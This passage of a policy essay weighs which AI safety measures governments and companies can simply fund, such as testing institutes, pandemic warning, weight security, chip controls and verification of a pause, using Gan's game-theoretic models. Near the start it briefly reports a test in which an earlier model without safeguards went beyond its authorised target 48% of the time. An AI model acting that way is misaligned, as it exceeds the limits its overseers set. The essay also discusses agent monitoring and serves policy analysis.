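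OpenAI then used the repair as a selling point. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test based on the attack, in which the previous model, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Some people also read Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between that sale and a call to slow down. Critics also suspect that rules on pacing would mainly protect the companies already in front. A chief executive can have commercial reasons for a warning and still believe it, so this suspicion doesn't settle whether Amodei is right.

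A company that pauses for selfish reasons can still be compared to a country that pays for asteroid defence, since Olson's privileged member is selfish too. But the United States got its share of a protection that everyone enjoys, while a company that repairs its own leaking test environment benefits mostly privately, by avoiding lawsuits and keeping its customers. If that private benefit alone exceeds what the company loses by pausing, the pause is no evidence of what it would give up for the rest of the world.

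The timing supports this second reading. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May, but the company paused only after the attack in July. The delay may have been due to ignorance rather than indifference, since the engineers did not understand what the traffic meant until an audit. OpenAI ended the September pause once it had repaired its own defences, regardless of the state of its rivals' defences. Gorbachev had used his pause in nuclear testing to press the United States to stop too, but OpenAI did not ask other companies to join its pause in its August announcement.

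The pauses also look short given how dangerous some insiders think AI is. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods work, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. If a company's leaders shared that estimate and thought their own restraint would remove even a small part of the danger, they would have reason to stop for much longer than 11 days. Either the leaders think the danger is smaller, or they think stopping on their own would achieve almost nothing, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge.

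A pause would be clearer evidence of sacrifice if the company had suffered no incident of its own, or if it continued the pause after fixing its problems. OpenAI's hold on its largest run, which ended ten days after the company announced it, comes closest because OpenAI wanted evidence about how its models would behave as well as stronger containment.

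## AI safety work that money alone can buy

A government can pay for much AI safety work without asking any company to slow down. It can fund research, test AI models itself, and prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks that AI might make easier to start. The spending precedents are a fair guide to this kind of work, because a country that pays for it keeps its lead. The more of the necessary protection a government can buy, the better these precedents apply to AI safety as a whole.

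### Testing, research and defence

Britain's AI Security Institute studies what advanced AI models can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the danger they pose. It is part of the science department, DSIT, which budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and plans to spend £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four years. Over those four years, the department will spend more than twice as much on the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the same settlement included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, roughly twice the institute's four-year total.

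The institute also pays outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 for work such as preventing misuse and keeping critical systems from failing. The fund could support 25 projects at the maximum grant.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to expand it to 184 staff and give it at least $84 million a year. Britain, whose economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's, already spends about as much on its own institute. China has set up a similar institute, and the Institute for Progress suggests that the international network of such institutes work with it on risk guidelines and verification.

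Defence against engineered pandemics protects people even if AI companies change nothing. The Institute for Progress proposes spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would add genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and hospital patients. If a pandemic would cost the United States $10 trillion, the system would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 1 in 125,000. A warning is a public good because every country can act on it, whereas the reserves of respirators and medicines that the institute also recommends mainly protect the country that holds them.

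How much AI adds to this danger is still uncertain. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of mid-2025, AI had no significant measured effect on novices' ability to create biological weapons, though models have kept improving on every biology benchmark. It argues for building defences now because attackers are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment, which take longer to build.

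Repairing open-source software is another shared good, because computers all over the world run the same code. A government that pays to fix it also protects its rivals. The Institute for Progress supports a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in this code with AI, and a separate project to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of it in a safer programming language. The paying country may lose a little advantage, since its spies can no longer use the flaws it has fixed.

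Software repair works best while defenders have better AI than attackers. The institute estimates that Chinese and freely downloadable models are around eight months behind the frontier and that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. By the time attackers can freely use a given model, defenders could have one about three times as capable. This margin would shrink if the leading companies paused while everyone else caught up, so a slowdown makes it more urgent to finish the repairs first.

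Better defences could also reduce how much restraint the world needs. If hospitals and computer networks can withstand more, companies can safely build somewhat more capable AI before anyone has to slow them down. But patched software and early warnings would do little against a system far more capable than humans that its developer could not control. Reducing that danger requires either more time or progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

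### A small bill

The proposed American budgets for testing and early warning total $164 million a year, which is about 0.002% of federal spending and half the share that goes to asteroid defence. If the United States or Britain underfunds this work, the reason can't be that it is expensive or that it helps China.

AI companies spend far more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, or nearly $6 million an hour. At that rate, it would spend as much as the British institute's annual budget in 14 hours, and as much as both proposed American budgets in a little over a day.

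A testing institute doesn't need as large a budget as the companies it tests, just as a food inspector doesn't need a supermarket's budget, but the gap is growing. The British institute's budget stays flat until 2029/30, while new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in three years. Cheaper chips would let the institute keep up with only part of this growth.

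### Protecting a lead that a country might want to use

Some spending does little to reduce the danger directly but would let a country slow down later while giving up less of its advantage. The most obvious example is protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. The Institute for Progress says AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. If the United States slowed down and China then stole the best American model, the United States would lose the lead that was supposed to let it slow down without falling behind.

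RAND, a research organisation, estimates that a data centre built to resist such theft would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale. These estimates are for a facility that runs finished models. Securing all the computers a company uses for training and experiments would cost far more, and strict security would probably slow its researchers down. Even so, the country that pays makes its lead safer instead of giving up advantage.

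Gan's two-country model gives a rough estimate of how much time a leader could gain by holding back its rival. The follower starts six months behind and, in the main scenario, makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader.

| Change to the follower | Months to catch a halted leader | Longest pause that keeps the lead (months) | Global risk with that pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
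| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

The second and third rows represent restrictions on chips, and the last row represents better protection of research secrets. The risks are calculated on the assumption that the danger ends once one country finishes. Gan does not estimate what any of these changes would cost or whether they are feasible.

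The value of secrecy depends on how much the follower was borrowing. For small changes, slowing the follower's own research by 10% gains the leader about a tenth of its lead, while slowing what the follower learns by 10% gains about a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead, either one gains about 0.6 months. If the follower borrowed nothing, the catch-up time would be no longer than the lead, and secrecy would gain no time.

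Export controls on chips cost the government little. Chipmakers bear most of the expense through lost sales, but they may lose little while chips are scarce, because they can sell to American customers instead. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50–100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in use is only about ten to one. It blames the gap on approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement against foreign chip factories, and Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services. The institute thinks tighter controls could raise the advantage above 100 to one, which would add several months to the American lead in AI. Combined with measures against distillation, tighter controls might extend the lead to more than two years in the best case.

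A longer lead, however, protects people only if the government uses some of the extra time for safety. If the United States bought an extra year and then raced just as fast, it would mostly have strengthened its own position. In that case, spending on chip controls would resemble ordinary military spending more than asteroid defence.

Tighter chip controls could make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's main example, the two countries would have equal control over the outcome of a race, and they can sustain a mutual pause for 18.9 months. If the leader would get 55% of the control, the pause lasts 10.8 months, and at 60% it lasts 2.9 months. The pause shortens because the follower gets less from keeping the agreement, while a successful secret advance would be worth as much as before. The controls might therefore lengthen the time China needs to catch up but also give it more reason to cheat.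 Gan does not combine the two effects, so it isn't clear which would be larger.

### What it costs to check on a rival

Two countries that agree to slow down need to know whether the other is doing so. The Institute for Progress describes several technologies that might help:

- Meters in a data centre could infer from its electricity use what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure parts of the chips could confirm how their owner is using them.
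- A country could re-run a small sample of its rival's computations to check that the results match.
- An AI inspector could examine secret information, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these is ready. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. A full rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building and attacking prototypes might cost tens of millions.

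One country could easily fund this work alone. As a precedent, the Institute for Progress points to Project Vela, in which the American military's research agency developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. The United States paid for technology meant to support restraint by both countries.

The most detailed plan for verifying an AI slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries would check on each other by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, tracing existing ones through sales records, and moving them all into licensed data centres that both could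 inspect. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects the first hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A company that spent $50 billion on data centres would then pay an extra $50–500 million. The group is less sure about secret programmes, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that many members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

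Gan's model shows why the price of monitoring matters so much. Let $m$ be the rate per month at which monitoring would expose a country that cheats, and let $w$ be the number of months the other country has to respond. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. Each unit of $m$ costs each country 27. The pause can hold only if some level of monitoring satisfies

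$$\frac{0.383}{w}\le m\le \frac{1.5}{27}.$$

The left side is the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, where 0.383 is $\ln\big((3.2-1)/(2.5-1)\big)$. The right side is the most monitoring either country will buy, since each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. Both conditions can hold as long as $w$ is at least 6.9 months. At first $w$ is 12 months, but it shrinks as computing power grows, because a cheating follower could catch up faster. It reaches 6.9 months in month 18.9.

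If monitoring costs half as much, each country can afford twice as much of it and needs only 3.4 months to respond, so the pause can hold until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need 13.8 months to respond. They never have that long, so no pause can begin.

Money spent on safety research can have a similar effect. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and both countries verify this, a pause becomes safer and cheating becomes less tempting. In Gan's illustration, this extends the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months if monitoring costs no more than before. If checking the safety research makes monitoring more expensive, the gain is smaller, and it disappears once the cost of monitoring rises by 27%.

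These dates depend heavily on the game's assumption of a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the 80% from Gan's main scenario, the leader would at first fear a race too much to restart its own programme if the other country cheated, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter cheating. In that case, a pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race somewhat less deadly. Cheaper monitoring still helps, but the 31.8-month figure is not a forecast.

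At the original price, one country could not pay for all the monitoring, because paying for both sides would double its own cost and no pause could begin. But if research first halved the price, then by the same inequality one country could pay for both sides, and the pause would again last 18.9 months. Early spending on verification could therefore make a single country willing to pay for monitoring that two rivals would otherwise have to fund together.

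Gan's price leaves out the advantage a country may give up by using verification technology on its own data centres. He notes an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones. Money alone can pay for developing the technology, and good technology would reduce the loss of advantage by revealing as little as possible.

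### Paying a rival to hold back

The United States paid former Soviet states to dismantle weapons through Cooperative Threat Reduction, so a leading AI power might also pay a rival to slow down. Gan's game does not include such payments, but one can add them. Suppose the leader promises the follower a payment worth 0.2, which is 13% of what the leader gains by pausing instead of racing, if both keep the pause to the end. The follower then has more to lose by cheating and needs less monitoring, and the pause lasts until about month 26 instead of 18.9. If the payment rises above about 0.24, however, the leader becomes too tempted to cheat, and no pause can begin.

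The hard part is finding something China wants, since it is far richer than the states that gave up their weapons in the 1990s. Other countries might also start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop.

In Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in exchange for Chinese restraint, rather than offering China money. Alexander argues that China would accept the deal partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. Less powerful countries would get something closer to ordinary payment, including data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI produces. If Plan A is right about what China would accept, compensating the main rival counts as giving up advantage, though compensating the other countries does not.

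### Discoveries that developers have to use

A technique that makes AI safer protects people only if developers use it, whereas deflecting an asteroid with a spacecraft requires nothing from anyone else. Publicly funded alignment research can therefore succeed as research and still provide little protection.

Suppose a government pays for a method that halves the danger from any AI company that adopts it. In Gan's model of three equally dangerous companies, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 50% if all three used the method without changing their speed. If only one did, the risk would fall to about 68%, a reduction roughly a quarter as large. That fraction is close to the delivered share when one company nearly halts its research, for the same reason.

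Companies will readily adopt a safety method that takes none of their resources, but many useful methods take some. OpenAI's automated monitoring of its agents uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a competitor that skips monitoring has more left for research. A funder would therefore do well to look for safety methods that take few resources to use, even if they are somewhat less effective than methods that take more.

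A government could also pay for companies to adopt safety methods. The Institute for Progress wants the American testing centre to sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams or help them install better monitoring. If the subsidy covers the whole burden, taxpayers bear the cost and the company doesn't fall behind its competitors. This would work for American companies but hardly for Chinese ones, which would have to adopt published methods by choice or under an agreement. Their choice matters a great deal. In Gan's two-country model, a follower that adopted half of the leader's progress in safety could halve the global risk.

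### Computing power and access to models

A grant of £200,000 is a reasonable sum for a few researchers, but it would buy only about one advanced AI server. The whole £5 million programme would buy about two racks. That is enough hardware to study small models and to test large ones that other people run, but not to repeat the training of a leading model with one step changed, which is necessary to answer some safety questions.

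AI models are also starting to do safety research themselves. The Institute for Progress cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. This was a single problem, and Anthropic sells the models it tested. But if the result holds more widely, researchers without the best models will fall far behind those who have them, and a funder who pays only for salaries will get less and less for the money.

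The same development could help funders, because they could rent thousands of AI systems to do research without waiting for universities to train people. But they would still depend on the companies to sell them access, and a company may use its best model internally for months before selling access to it, or never sell it.

Safety research on the companies' own scale would cost billions of dollars a year. Gan assumes that a company puts 5% of its computing power into safety. If the company spends $50 billion a year on computing, that share is worth $2.5 billion, and raising it to 25% would take another $10 billion. That increase would be about 0.14% of American federal spending if the government paid for it, nearly five times the share that Cooperative Threat Reduction took. Paying for three such companies would cost $30 billion a year. The United States could afford that, but it is far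 more than any country spent in the cases where it paid alone or took the lead in paying.

The extra computing power would bring diminishing returns. In Gan's formula, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the amount, so five times as much computing power makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Chips are also scarce, so a government that bought this much quickly would take some of them from capability research, slowing the work that spending was supposed to leave unrestrained.

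### Companies that use safety gains to go faster

Safer methods may also encourage companies to speed up. Gan calculates what happens in the three-company model if every company must put more computing power into safety but can still choose how much to put into making its AI more capable.

| Share for safety | Share for capability research when companies race | Risk when they race | Risk under a common rule on speed |
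| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Each company will wait another month only if waiting reduces the danger enough to make up for a lower chance of winning the commercial prize. Safety research leaves less danger for waiting to remove, so another month no longer meets that condition, and the companies speed up by putting more into research.

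By Gan's formulas, a safety share of 25% would cut the risk to about 46% if the companies kept capability research at 50%. But they race faster, which raises the risk to 53.6% and cancels about a quarter of the reduction. The effect is similar when safety research becomes more productive, which public grants might achieve. A 25% productivity gain would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. For the productivity gains Gan tries, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction.

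This makes safety spending less effective, but the risk still falls in every case, so it is not a reason to avoid the spending. The model probably exaggerates the effect at a 25% safety share. The companies put the other 75% of their computing power into capability research, which leaves none for customers. The model allows this because revenue during the race doesn't enter their payoff. Real companies need revenue to pay for chips, so they would have less room to speed up.

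The model could also understate the problem, because it assumes safety knowledge only reduces danger. A method that gets an AI system to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better research assistant, so a company could go faster without putting more computing power into research.

Even if companies did not speed up, more safety research would reduce risk much less in this model than a speed limit would. Raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% would cut risk by 29 percentage points at the old speed, while a common speed limit would cut it by 69 points with the safety share still at 5%. This result depends on Gan's assumption that five times the computing power makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast. If AI researchers are much more productive than Gan assumes, money could replace more of the slowdown.

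### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and has no terms on how fast they may develop AI.

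Complying with the accord takes almost nothing but money. Auditors and internal controls cost a large AI company very little, and because six major companies signed, none falls behind the other five by keeping its promise. The accord therefore fits the spending precedents well, and it has the same limits as safety spending in general.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits can lower risk only by making companies do more or better safety work, and the table above gives a rough idea of how much that might help. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each company decide how fast to go.

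This conclusion follows partly from how Gan applies the model. He assumes the audits affect safety effort but not the speed of research, and he says the model doesn't measure how well the auditing works. An auditor who finds a serious danger might persuade the board committee to stop a training run, which would slow the company down. The accord doesn't require the company to slow down, and audit results can stay secret, so competitors wouldn't know whether it had. A company that stopped alone after such an audit would give up the kind of advantage that the accord otherwise leaves untouched.

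Gan finds one way to slow the companies without a limit on their speed. If all of them immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would have no more reason to hurry than under a common rule. Publishing costs almost no money, but it gives away every technical lead. Foreign rivals would also read the results, which the model doesn't account for. For a country worried about China, publishing would therefore be one of the measures that give up the most advantage.

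### Sorting the measures

The table groups the main measures by what the payer gives up, though some could fit in more than one group. An audit costs only money unless it finds a problem. Safety research costs a company only money if the computing power it uses would otherwise have served customers, not the company's other research.

| Kind | Measure | Who pays | Money | Advantage given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
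| Pure spending | Government testing institutes | Each government | £60 million a year in Britain; at least $84 million proposed in the US | None |
| Pure spending | Grants for outside research | Governments | £5 million in one British programme | None, unless rivals use the results to speed up |
| Pure spending | Pandemic early warning | US government | $80 million a year proposed | None |
| Pure spending | Repairing shared software | US government and AI companies | A three-year programme, still only a proposal | Some software flaws that spies could use |
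| Pure spending | Protecting model weights | Governments and AI companies | $37–345 million for one data centre | None, and it protects the lead |
| Pure spending | Chip export controls | Mostly chipmakers | Lost sales | None, and they extend the lead |
| Pure spending | Developing verification technology | Governments and donors | Tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster | None |
| Mixed | Audits under the White House Accord | AI companies | Small | Little, unless an audit finds a danger |
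| Mixed | Raising a company's safety share from 5% to 25% | The company or a government | About $10 billion a year for a company of OpenAI's size | Up to a few months a year if it comes out of other research |
| Mixed | Inspecting each other's data centres | Both countries | Billions of dollars at first | Some research secrets |
| Mixed | Paying a rival to hold back | The leading country | Whatever the rival accepts | None if the rival takes money, but the lead if it wants a tie |
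| Restraint | Publishing all capability research | AI companies | Almost none | Every technical lead |
| Restraint | Strict limits on computing power for research | AI companies | Little, and revenue may rise | Seven to nine months in the first year |
| Restraint | A full pause | AI companies | Delayed products | Twelve months of progress each year |
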